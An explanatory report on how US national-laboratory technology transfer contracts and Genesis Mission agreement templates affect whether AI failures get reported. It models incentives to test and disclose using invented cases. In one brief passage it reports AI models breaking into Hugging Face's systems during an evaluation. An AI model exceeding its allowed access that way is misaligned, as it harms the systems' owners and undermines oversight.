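# How technology transfer agreements affect the disclosure of AI system failures

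## National laboratories, AI companies and the agreements between them

A technology transfer agreement is a contract under which a public laboratory and an outside party share research, equipment, data or rights in results. US national laboratories now use such agreements to build and test artificial intelligence (AI) with the companies that develop it. The terms determine who owns the results, what the partners keep secret and what they must report, so they also affect whether a partner who sees an AI system fail reports the failure, and to whom. The relevant law is mainly American because these contracts are based on US statutes.

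### Who signs

The Department of Energy owns most of the laboratories at issue and pays for their work, but it hires contractors to operate 16 of its 17 laboratories. The contractor, which may be a university, a company or a joint venture, manages the site and employs the scientists. The University of California, for example, runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. When one of these laboratories makes an agreement with an AI company, the contractor is the legal party. Because the scientists are not federal officials, the rules on what officials must report or keep confidential may not apply to them directly.

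Congress began building the legal basis for sharing in 1980. Until then, federal agencies usually kept title to the inventions they had paid for. The Stevenson-Wydler Act of that year made technology transfer part of the federal laboratories' job. Congress explained in the act's opening findings, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, that universities and federal laboratories made many discoveries, but that putting them to use depended largely on business and labour, and that American industrial innovation might be lagging. The Bayh-Dole Act, also of 1980, let universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the inventions they made with federal money if they reported each one to the agency.

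The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 then created the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, in section 3710a of Title 15. At first, only government-operated laboratories could sign one. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 amended the law to include contractor-operated laboratories, among them nearly all of the Energy Department's.

The eleven findings in the 1980 law concern growth, trade, jobs, small firms and public services. None concerns reporting technology that does not work, which is unsurprising in a law about spreading useful inventions. A duty to report failures therefore has to come from somewhere else, and often the contract is the only possible source.

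### Kinds of agreement

Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party may both contribute staff, facilities, equipment and data to joint work, but only the outside party may contribute money. A memorandum of understanding is much looser. The signatories record what they hope to do together, usually without binding either side or settling who owns anything.

An other transaction agreement is a way of paying for research. It is called "other" because it is not a procurement contract, grant, cooperative agreement or loan. Most of the standard rules for those instruments do not automatically apply to it, so a duty to report exists only if the negotiated text, or a law that applies regardless, creates one.

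A licence allows one side, on stated conditions, to use something the other owns, such as a patent, a program or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). A user facility agreement gives outside researchers time on a laboratory's instruments for their own experiments. Under the Energy Department's usual terms, researchers who plan to publish pay nothing for that time, while those who want to keep their results private pay the full cost. A data use agreement sets out what each side may do with the data it receives from the other, and in AI projects it usually covers the models too.

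### The present partnerships

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) reports that the model was in place by December, and that more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories had spent a session trying out AI models on problems from their own fields and giving structured feedback. The developer can learn about failures from such feedback. Neither announcement describes a way for that information to reach other developers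 or the public, though the contracts behind them may.

The national laboratories and AI companies both have good reasons to work together. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to the laboratories' decades of archived data and to supercomputers that can generate more by simulation, at a time when AI companies are running short of good training data. Congress has added $150 million in funding. CSIS also found that the public plans for these partnerships gave only broad ambitions.

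The memoranda of understanding do not fill that gap. The Energy Department signed them with 24 companies in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. OpenAI's memorandum provides for sharing information and leaves projects to later agreements. The wording also varies between companies. The start-up Radical AI told FedScoop that it had gone back and forth with the department to customise its text.

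All this now contributes to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes its aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade by using AI. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific datasets, models trained on those datasets, and tools for AI-directed experiments. It also provides for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

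The programme had grown to 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 team awards, and eleven partners have since promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion of that and OpenAI $200 million.

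The order directed the Secretary of Energy to draw up standard partnership agreements, along with policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets, cybersecurity and the vetting of users. It contains no instruction about reporting errors made by the AI systems. As LawAI, a legal research institute, points out, the order could not create new legal authority, so the contracts written under it still rest on older statutes.

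### How the Genesis Mission contracts fit together

Few signed agreements are public, but the templates are. In July 2026 the Department of Energy posted *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). The number in the title refers to a call for applications. Applicants receive editable copies when they negotiate an award, so a signed contract may differ from the sample.

A project that joins a company to a laboratory would typically rest on four documents.

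| Document | Who signs it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreement (the funding agreement) | The department and the company | Federal money, deliverables, reports to the department, rights in the company's results |
| Operating contract | The department and the operating contractor | The running of the laboratory, rights in its staff's results |
| Bridge agreement | The operating contractor and the company | The joint work and the exchange of results |
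| Data use agreement | The operating contractor and the company | Ownership, use, safety checks and release of data and models |

Depending on the version of the funding agreement, the department either reimburses costs or pays a fixed sum for each milestone once it has accepted the work. For fixed-sum funding, the milestones are signing the agreements with collaborators, preparing the data, delivering an AI model that performs as specified, and closing out the project. The company has 30 days to sign the collaborator agreements and must give the department copies, from which it may black out sensitive business terms unrelated to compliance.

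The bridge agreement is short and cites section 3710a, the CRADA statute, as its authority. In keeping with that statute, its cover is marked "No Funds Exchanged", and the department pays the laboratory and the company separately. The two sides agree to finalise the data use agreement "promptly", which suggests that joint work could begin before that document exists. Teams that intend to publish everything can use an open version of the bridge agreement, which has no data use agreement attached.

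Under the bridge agreement, each side's work remains subject to its own funding agreement, and each side's contract with the department determines the rights in what it produces. An employee of the laboratory's contractor and an employee of the company who see the same AI agent misbehave may therefore be subject to different reporting rules. A second company that uses the same platform under its own bridge agreement is not a party to the first company's contract and has no evident right under it to be told about any failure.

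### Failures, near misses and dangerous capabilities

An AI system fails when it does something materially different from what its developers or users intended or claimed, whether or not harm follows. For example, a model that is much less accurate than its developer announced has failed even if it harms nobody. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a safeguard.

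A dangerous capability is an ability that could help someone cause grave harm, and a model can have one while working as designed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the threshold the company calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding did not involve a malfunction, so a contract that covers only faults and breakdowns could miss it. The sample data use agreement is broader on this point, at least in its definitions, because it defines "High-Risk AI" as systems whose "misuse or failure" could materially affect safety or security.

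Whether anyone hears of such an event depends on whether the partner who knows about it is allowed to disclose it, is obliged to, and has reason to. The open version of the bridge agreement permits disclosure but requires little of it. Both parties and the government hold unlimited rights in all the information that the joint work generates, so neither party can claim that a failed test is confidential. But apart from a final report, the agreement doesn't require anyone to write up the test.

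A company can also have a duty to report without much motive to do so. The sample funding agreement requires a company to report any violation of export controls immediately, but one that fears the penalty and expects nobody to notice has little reason to comply. Conversely, an operator may badly want to warn a colleague at another laboratory but find that the relevant log carries a secrecy marking.

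Disclosure also needs an audience, and four audiences matter. The partner can switch the system off or repair it. The funding agency can withhold a payment or alert its other laboratories. Other developers can look for the same weakness in their own models. The public, including scientists who rely on published results, can decide how far to trust the system and the people who run it. A company may report a failure faithfully to one of these audiences without telling the other three, so a statement that a failure was reported is incomplete unless it specifies who was told.

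### Three cases on one platform

The following three cases and their figures are invented. They all take place on a shared platform at the same national laboratory, which is run by an operating contractor. Two AI companies supply models to the platform. Each company has its own funding agreement, bridge agreement and data use agreement, all similar to the 2026 samples.

Suppose an AI agent built by the first company adjusts the magnets of a small particle accelerator. One night it sends a current setting ten times too high. An operator, who works for the contractor, notices and cancels it before the power supply responds. There is no injury or damage, and the experiment loses four minutes. The company does not know that its agent made a mistake, and another laboratory is about to install the same agent. Reporting the near miss would mean paperwork for the operator, while most of the benefit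 would go to people the operator has never met. The scenario is plausible because one of the projects that the Department of Energy announced in October 2026 is to run particle accelerators autonomously, on an AI platform that several laboratories share.

The second company has promised the Department of Energy a model that predicts with at least 90 per cent accuracy which new alloys will crack. The model scores 93 per cent. Nine days before the company is due to claim its milestone payment, one of its engineers discovers that many of the test alloys also appear in the training data. On alloys that are new to it, the model scores 71 per cent. Nobody outside the company is likely to notice the overlap soon. Under the department's sample agreement, the department pays only after verifying that the model meets the agreed criteria, and it may end the agreement over a missed deadline. It must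 also give the company a chance to correct rejected work. Disclosing the problem would therefore delay the payment but would not necessarily lose the company its award.

A chemist employed by the operating contractor uses the first company's general-purpose model to plan routine syntheses. One question comes close to the synthesis of a known toxic agent, and the model suggests a practical way around a step that most people without specialist training fail to complete. The chemist checks the answer and finds it correct. This is a capability finding, because the model has done what its developer built it to do and given good advice on chemistry.

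Deciding whom to tell is harder in this case. Publishing the details would be the natural remedy for the inflated score, but here it could give the method to people who should not have it. The company can restrict only its own model. Some of the people best able to judge the danger work in government, for instance at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models by agreement with their developers. Laboratories do deliberately test for such dangers, and OpenAI had worked with Los Alamos on the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons before it put a model on Venado. The chemist, however, was not running a test and has only the platform's ordinary contracts for guidance.

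## When it pays to look for a failure and to report it

A partner whose AI system may be failing decides whether to spend money looking for the failure and, if it finds one, whether to tell anyone. The accelerator operator and the chemist came across their findings during ordinary work, so they only had to decide whether to report. An engineer discovered the inflated score by checking the test alloys against the training data. When a failure stays hidden until somebody looks, a rule that makes reporting expensive can backfire, because a partner that expects to regret what it finds can choose not to look.

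### When silence gives bad news away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who know the quality of their goods will disclose it even if no law requires them to. Suppose many companies each know the safety score of their own model, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers who hear nothing from a company assume the average score, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent now average 25. Buyers work this out, and every company above 25 publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. If unravelling worked in AI partnerships, the Department of Energy would hardly need a duty to report, because it could treat a missing test result as a bad one.

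The argument assumes that buyers know the company has tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop that assumption and model buyers who cannot tell a firm that never tested its product from one that tested it and is hiding the result. Suppose that half of the companies in the invented example have never tested. Buyers then expect a silent company's model to score about 41, the average across the untested companies and the tested ones that prefer to keep quiet. A company whose model scored 10 in testing stays silent, and buyers treat the model as a 41.

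AI developers are often in this position. They know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of that information stays with them. The department could not tell from outside whether the second company had ever looked for overlap in its data, so it would learn little from the company's silence.

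Disclosure may also cost too much. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s that when disclosure is costly, only sellers with good enough news disclose. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains possible if and only if the cost never exceeds the value that the information implies, even for the worst possible news. A small cost therefore need not prevent full disclosure, although partial disclosure may also be a stable outcome. A partner that would lose millions by admitting a defect is unlikely to meet this condition.

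Finally, the audience has to notice what is missing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites research showing that when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food tended to disclose and the others often did not, while compulsory labels changed what people bought. AI developers can be just as selective about which test results they publish. The Genesis Mission sample does little to correct this, because it stops a company from withholding general results that demonstrate achievements but has no matching exception for disappointing ones.

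### What a duty to report does to testing

If a firm's silence does not reveal bad news, the obvious remedy is a duty to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell studied how such a duty affects testing. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes, and the cost varies between firms. A firm that tests publishes good news and hides bad news unless it has a duty to disclose, in which case it must publish whatever it learns.

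The duty to disclose leads fewer firms to test, because it makes testing less valuable to them in two ways. A firm that tests can no longer hide a bad result, and a firm that does not test is better off than before because customers no longer take its silence as a sign of bad news. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. A duty lets customers learn everything firms know, but firms know more without one, and some of the extra tests produce good news that customers would not otherwise have heard. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for when each rule is better. They show that if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm under a duty gains only half as much from testing as society does, which suggests that it will test too little.

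The result changes under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then expect compensation and don't need to know the risk before they buy, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If the firm pays only when it was negligent, the original result still holds.

The model understates AI developers' incentive to test their products because it assumes that firms cannot repair a product after learning how dangerous it is. AI developers often can, which gives them a reason to test even when they must report the results.

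Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found two advantages in letting offenders report themselves: the authority does not have to spend money on detecting them, and offenders face a known penalty instead of a gamble. A factory that has spilled waste and has a one in five chance of paying a $15 million fine expects to lose $3 million. If the authority accepts slightly less than $3 million from anyone who confesses, the factory will confess, and spilling waste will still be almost as unattractive as before.

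But the factory already knows about the spill, while an AI partner may have to pay for a test to find out whether the system has failed. A sanction low enough for the partner to report a known failure may still be high enough to deter it from testing.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An AI system has a failure with probability 0.1. A test costs $50,000 and always finds the failure if there is one. Repairing the failure is worth $1 million to the partner, and reporting it costs the partner $2 million. A partner that has a duty to report but hides a failure it knows about has a 0.2 chance of being caught and paying a $15 million penalty. A partner that never tested has nothing to report and pays no penalty.

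If a partner would report a failure it found, its net gain from finding one is the gain from repair minus the cost of reporting. The value of testing is that net gain times the chance of a failure, minus the price of the test. If the partner would stay silent, the expected penalty replaces the cost of reporting.

| Rule | Value of testing to the partner | What the partner does |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.1 × $1 million − $50,000 = $50,000 | Tests, repairs, stays silent |
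| Duty to report | 0.1 × ($1 million − $2 million) − $50,000 = −$150,000 | Does not test |
| Duty to report, with leniency that cuts the cost of reporting to $300,000 | 0.1 × ($1 million − $300,000) − $50,000 = $20,000 | Tests, repairs, reports |

Under the duty without leniency, a partner that knew of a failure would report it, since hiding it carries an expected penalty of $3 million and reporting costs $2 million. But the duty also ensures that the partner does not look for failures, so a failure that it would have found and quietly repaired under no duty stays in the system.

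As long as reporting costs $2 million, changing the penalty does not help. A penalty below $2.5 million leaves the partner testing and hiding what it finds, and any larger penalty stops it from testing. The partner will both test and report only if reporting costs less than $500,000. Once leniency has cut that cost to $300,000, any penalty above $1.5 million makes the partner report, so the department could give up most of the $15 million without losing anything. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, also finds that the harshest rule need not be the best. In that model, a bank gets early access to an AI model so that it can find and repair flaws in its software before an attacker finds them, and the best policy can be to make the bank liable for only part of the harm.

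Leniency usually comes with conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, proposes reduced penalties for companies that find a problem through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it.

Leniency also relies on the partner's own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the chance of a failure at 1 in 100, when it is really 1 in 10, values the same test at minus $43,000 and skips it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a tax on expected harm does not produce the best outcome because developers disagree about the risks of their algorithms and the regulator cannot see what they believe. They propose instead that the regulator choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, after which it decides whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it.

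A duty to test works in a similar way, because the partner no longer decides whether to look for failures. In the worked example, the partner would lose $150,000 on average by testing and reporting at full cost, so it will comply if skipping the test would cost it more than that. A missing test is also much easier to notice than a hidden failure. If the department refuses to pay without a test report, it is almost certain to notice a skipped test, so withholding a little over $150,000 is enough. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), an earlier version of the same research, found that compulsory testing together with liability for harm gives the best outcome when tests are cheap, even if the developer could not pay for all the harm it might cause.

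Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government able to control testing perfectly should also require disclosure, but they doubt that it knows enough to control testing that well. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test with a heavier one or check how long the cables last. An AI partner could likewise formally meet its duty by running a $5,000 test that is unlikely to find anything. Who bears the cost also matters, because a company that expects to lose $150,000 on each project may ask for a larger award or decline to take part.

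### What reporting costs under the Genesis Mission terms

In the Department of Energy's sample milestone agreement, a figure like $2 million would most likely come from the schedule of payments. The department funds each later milestone only after approving the one before. It has ten business days to accept or reject a piece of work, and correcting rejected work takes more time, on a timetable the two sides agree on. The project also has a go/no-go review at six months, for which the company writes a self-assessment comparing its results with its goals and explaining any shortfall.

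The termination terms are harsher. Failing to meet a milestone is a material breach, and if the department ends the agreement, it may keep all the money it has not yet paid.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the remaining payments are worth $6.8 million to the company after its costs, and that admitting a defect carries a one in four chance of termination. The expected loss from termination is then $1.7 million. Delay and rework add $300,000, which brings the cost of reporting to the $2 million assumed above. If the department promised not to terminate over a defect that the company reports and corrects, reporting would cost only $300,000, and testing would pay.

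Under the cost-reimbursement version of the sample, a bad test result does not hold up a payment, though the six-month review still applies. A party that reports a failure therefore probably loses less under that version, which is a reason to prefer it for projects where failures are likely and hard to see from outside.

Companies have reasons besides the payment schedule to avoid looking for failures or reporting them. A written finding can become evidence in a lawsuit, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes companies that bury the results of their own investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence, as already happens in cyber insurance. Under the sample, a company must indemnify the government against claims arising from the project unless the government was at fault, which gives it some reason to worry about such evidence. Delays are also likely to become more expensive,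 because more capable models may earn more, and a company then loses more when transparency holds up a release, as CDT (2025), a digital rights group, points out.

Whether it pays to report a failure also depends on who will see the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that AI companies may be more willing to host outside reviewers if nothing becomes public, but then nobody outside the company can press it to fix what the reviewers found. Reporting only to the department would be a similar compromise.

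The second company's inflated score shows how these terms affect both decisions. Before the engineer checked the data, the company had a score of 93 per cent against a target of 90. The check would have cost little, but it could only endanger the payment, and the company had little to gain from it until somebody else measured the model. A milestone payment that depends on a score gives the company a reason to look hard for problems while the score is too low and to stop looking once it meets the target.

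Now that the engineer knows the true figure is 71 per cent, the company has to decide whether to report it. The sample agreement requires it to report problems that materially impair its ability to meet the project's objectives, which this surely does. Hiding the problem might work for a while, because the department will also get 93 per cent if it verifies the milestone with the company's own test set. But government auditors can inspect the project's records for three years after the final report, and scientists who use the model on new alloys will find it wrong far more often than they were told to expect. The chance of detection may well be above the 0.2 in the worked example.

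The company's cheapest honest option is probably to tell the department about the problem before the deadline. The company is unlikely to gain 19 percentage points in nine days, but the department can agree in writing to change a milestone. The department doesn't have to grant an extension, though, and asking for one reveals the problem.

The company would be in a worse legal position if a manager had heard about the suspected overlap and told the engineer not to check. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat someone as having known a fact if they were aware that it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) applies the doctrine to companies and argues that refusing to run a simple, reliable test could count as evidence. The doctrine does limit a company's freedom not to look, but narrowly, because a partner that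 sees only a one in ten chance of a failure, as in the worked example, is hardly aware of a high probability.

The parties could avoid much of the problem when they draft the milestone. The sample leaves the performance criteria blank for negotiation, so they could agree to measure accuracy on alloys that the department has withheld. The department would then look for failures itself.

### Several companies on one platform

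The worked example has one partner, which receives the whole gain from a repair. On a shared platform, much of that gain may go to others. If the partner's own share in the example fell below $500,000, it would not test even if it were allowed to keep the result secret. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it is not fully paid for the benefits, whereas competition generally pushes the firms that use the model to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit.

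The laboratory knows its own equipment best, but if the contracts required only the laboratory to test the accelerator agent, the first company might test it less before delivery. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar arrangement, in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system, a specialist adapts it, and the two share the revenue. In the model, a weak safety standard imposed on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard. A co-author explained in Fast Company Middle East that the original developer may do less because the specialist does more.

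A company's incentives also depend on its rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may release AI too early to get ahead, or hold back to free-ride on a rival's experience. A rule that shares every failure report with all the companies on a platform could encourage such free-riding, but it also helps them avoid repeating the same mistake.

A company may also not believe a rival's warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories that can share their private evidence of danger. Each has reason to suspect the other of exaggerating to slow it down, and a laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence undermines trust in all its evidence. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. If the first company says without proof that its model can help with a toxic synthesis,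 it might therefore do little to persuade the second, but publishing the proof would be dangerous.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models account for reputation only slightly or not at all. A company may hide a failure to protect its reputation, or disclose one because exposure by someone else would be worse. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during an internal evaluation. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI also informed the European Union's AI Office. The case is weak evidence that companies sometimes disclose more than a narrow calculation would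 predict, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and OpenAI may have expected investigators to trace it.

The models also treat a company as a single decision-maker. The engineer who found the overlap would not personally lose the $2 million, and may care more about an honest result, a bonus or the opinion of colleagues. Many scientists would follow professional norms and correct a wrong figure simply because it is wrong. Staff also affect the chance of detection. The sample forbids the company to use confidentiality agreements that stop employees from lawfully reporting fraud, waste or abuse to federal investigators, so a manager who decides to hide a failure cannot be sure that staff will stay silent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of how AI companies respond to testing, lists whistleblowers and hidden failures discovered by auditors among the things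 it does not model. None of the calculations above includes the personal risk to people who report, which protecting their identity could reduce.

For some failures, the partner's interests align with everyone else's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when they cover risks that all the reporters want to know about, or when they protect reporters from penalties. The accelerator near miss is close to a shared risk, since every laboratory that uses the agent would want to know about it. The inflated score mainly endangers the department and the scientists who rely on the model, while admitting it would hurt only the company.

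The worked example also leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the failure would cost other laboratories $3 million unless somebody warned them. A partner that repaired its own copy and stayed silent would not prevent that loss. Most of the $2 million that reporting costs the partner is money that the department would keep, so it is not a loss to society. If only the $300,000 for delay and rework counts as a real cost, testing and reporting are worth $320,000 to society. The partner would still refuse to test, because it expects to lose $150,000 itself.

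## What a cooperative research agreement keeps secret

A partner that wants to report a failure may already have promised to keep it confidential. When a company works with a national laboratory, that promise is usually based on one paragraph of the CRADA statute, which Congress wrote to protect the commercial value of research. The same paragraph affects how freely either side can share records of an AI system's mistakes.

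### What the statute protects

Paragraph (c)(7) of section 3710a in the U.S. Code has separate rules for information a company brings to the work and information the work produces. If the government obtains a trade secret or confidential commercial information from a company during a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), nobody may disclose it. This ban has no time limit and gives the laboratory no discretion. Congress borrowed the definition of confidential information from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records but exempts business secrets that the government obtained from others.

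The FOIA exemption would not naturally cover results that a laboratory produced itself. Congress therefore allowed the laboratory to protect a result for up to five years if it would have been a trade secret or confidential business information had the company supplied it. This protection can include exemption from FOIA. At a contractor-operated laboratory, the agency decides whether to protect the result.

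The five years of protection start when someone develops the information. In a three-year project, a test log from the first month loses protection about two years after the project ends, and a log from the last month about five years after. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

Since 2021, agencies have been able to authorise protection for up to 30 years if the information, "including nuclear technology", could reasonably take that long to commercialise. Congress applied this longer limit to agreements already in force, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Information about an AI model for designing reactors might qualify, but information about a model that goes on sale within a year probably would not, however dangerous it is, because the only criterion is the time to commercialisation.

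The statute allows joint results to be kept secret but does not require it, so a laboratory and a company could agree at the outset that neither will restrict records of failures in their joint work. The laboratory must still keep secret the company's confidential records of how the same AI agent failed for an earlier customer, although the company could release those itself.

AI makes it harder to distinguish what a company supplies from what the research produces. When a laboratory scientist asks a company's model a question, the answer could count as information obtained from the company or as a research result. Congress did not have this problem in mind when it added the paragraph in 1989. Treating the answer as a research result seems more natural, since it did not exist before the joint work. The classification matters because a confidential answer would stay secret indefinitely if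 it counted as information obtained from the company.

### Proprietary, protected and unmarked information

Model contracts implement the statute through a system of markings. The National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Short Form CRADA* (2026) is a clear example, although the laboratory is unusual among the Energy Department's laboratories because the government runs it directly.

| | Proprietary information | Protected information | Unmarked information |
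|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Trade secrets and confidential business information developed privately, outside the agreement | Joint results that would have been proprietary if they had come from outside the government | Everything else the parties produce or supply |
| Who marks it | The party that supplies it | The party whose employees produced it | Nobody |
| How long the restriction lasts | No fixed limit | Up to five years | No restriction |
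| Who may see it | The parties, the laboratory's subcontractors and certain federal employees | People who need it for the joint work, certain federal employees, and other Energy Department facilities if the department asks | Anyone |

The federal employees in the table are those subject to a criminal law against disclosing business secrets. Under the NETL terms, both kinds of restriction end early if the information becomes public through no fault of either party, or if a party's employees develop it without having seen the restricted version. A second team that finds the same fault on its own may therefore be free to discuss it.

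Under the Department of Energy's sample terms for proprietary Genesis Mission projects, the government generally has unlimited rights, including the right to publish, in data that a company delivers without an authorised notice. A wrong marking is easier to fix than a missing one, because the government must give the company at least 30 days to correct the marking before the government removes it. A company therefore has good reason to mark a test log first and decide later whether the marking was necessary.

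### Records of failure under the Genesis Mission terms

The sample data use agreement defines "AI artifact" to include datasets, code, models, prompts, outputs, documentation and evaluation suites. The party that generates such an artifact during the project may mark it as protected for five years. A record of an AI failure usually consists of the prompt that triggered the failure, the output, the test that exposed it and somebody's notes, all of which fall under this definition.

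The statute still sets a limit. Fermilab's *Contractor's Obligations Regarding Funding Opportunity Announcement DE-FOA-0003612 Genesis Mission* (2026), a clause in the operating contract of a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, allows subcontractors to protect data only consistently with paragraph (c)(7). An AI artifact qualifies only if it is also commercially confidential. This requirement may exclude little, since a company can argue that its rivals would benefit from knowing which approaches failed, and the sample terms include no routine check of markings.

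Once a company has validly marked its data, the department may remove the marking for only four reasons: the protection period has ended, the data have become available elsewhere, the company has released them without requiring confidentiality, or the company has broken the rules on foreign access. A safety problem is not one of these reasons. If a protected log showed that an agent was dangerous, the department could stop using the agent and warn its other laboratories, but it would need the company's written permission to publish the log.

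Even unmarked data may be restricted, depending on which side deploys the finished model. If the company does, the department and the laboratory promise not to distribute non-public project artifacts, marked or not, outside the government for two years after the agreement ends, except to contractors who have signed confidentiality agreements. If the laboratory's contractor deploys it, the company makes a similar promise with no end date.

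This conflicts with the bridge agreement, which gives both parties unlimited rights in all unmarked information from the joint work. The sample has no rule on which document prevails, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise following the stricter one. When partners choose who will deploy a model, they may also be deciding, without realizing it, who can talk about its failures.

The bridge agreement forbids the parties to exchange anything they consider confidential, except protected data, until a data use agreement allows it. A company that wanted to warn the laboratory privately about a known defect in its existing model would have to wait for that second agreement or give up confidentiality. The Fermilab clause reduces this problem for subcontractors, who must normally settle how they will protect shared data before work begins.

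### Open successes and closed failures

The sample milestone schedule lists four things that a company may not protect when it delivers data or a model: a summary report, general test results that demonstrate breakthroughs or achievements, general data that demonstrate progress towards the department's targets, and research data in publications. The list does not include results that show a failure. The department probably wanted to be free to announce successes, not to hide failures, but the public record could still be misleading.

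Suppose 20 projects each try an AI method on the same task. Five succeed and publish their results, while the other 15 fail and protect theirs from disclosure. A scientist who reads only the public results would find five successes out of five, although the true success rate was one in four.

Summary reports could correct this impression, but the sample does not specify what they must contain at each milestone. It does specify that the final report opens with a summary of the project's "major accomplishments" and their commercial benefits. The comparison with the original goals and the account of problems appear in the body of the report, which the company may mark as protected. The public could therefore read about the accomplishments immediately but have to wait five years to read about the problems. The department can reject an inaccurate report, which should discourage a company from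 leaving a central failure out of the summary.

The six-month self-assessment and the annual progress reports disclose more, because both must cover missed goals and actual or expected problems. If an important finding is not for public release, the company leaves it out of the results section and adds a note saying whom to contact, so readers know something is missing. These reports go to department staff. The sample classes them as management reporting, and its definition of data excludes management information, so it is unclear whether the data terms give the department a right to publish them.

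The government can still see information marked as protected. The standard notice permits disclosure within the government and to its contractors, and auditors have unrestricted access to a project's records. The missing exception for failures therefore has little effect on what the department can learn and mainly affects the public and other developers, who may be using the same method or model. Even with this access, the government may miss failures, because an auditor who has never heard of a failed test is unlikely to ask for its log.

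The department could fix much of this through the data management plan it already requires. Each company submits the plan before signing and proposes which types of data the department should protect and which it may release immediately. The department could ask companies to make general test results releasable, whether good or bad. Companies would probably accept this more readily before anyone knows how the tests will turn out than after a bad result.

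### The NIST AI consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, also uses a CRADA for a consortium it founded in 2023 to develop ways of measuring AI systems. The consortium has brought together more than 280 organisations, by NIST's count, and MeriTalk lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members.

Under NIST's 2023 template, consortium members share their results with each other and give the resulting inventions to the public. They may not disclose results outside the consortium until NIST publishes the collective results. The template excludes tests of specific models that raise national security concerns.

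A Genesis Mission partner can keep a result from its competitors for five years, whereas consortium members share results with competitors from the start. If one member discovered that a popular safety test was unreliable, the others could stop relying on it much sooner than if the finding were a protected Genesis result. But a member that thought the public should know immediately could not publish the finding alone and would have to wait for NIST, however long that took.

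NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, and existing members must sign an amendment to their agreements. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amendment limits members' public statements about the consortium to a fixed three-sentence statement. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send opinion articles and similar pieces to NIST for clearance. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who exceed these limits.

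The FAQs do not mention any change to the terms on results or inventions, so the 2023 rules may well still apply. If they do, a member that announced a failure found in consortium work would risk breaking both the 2023 restriction on results and the new one on publicity.

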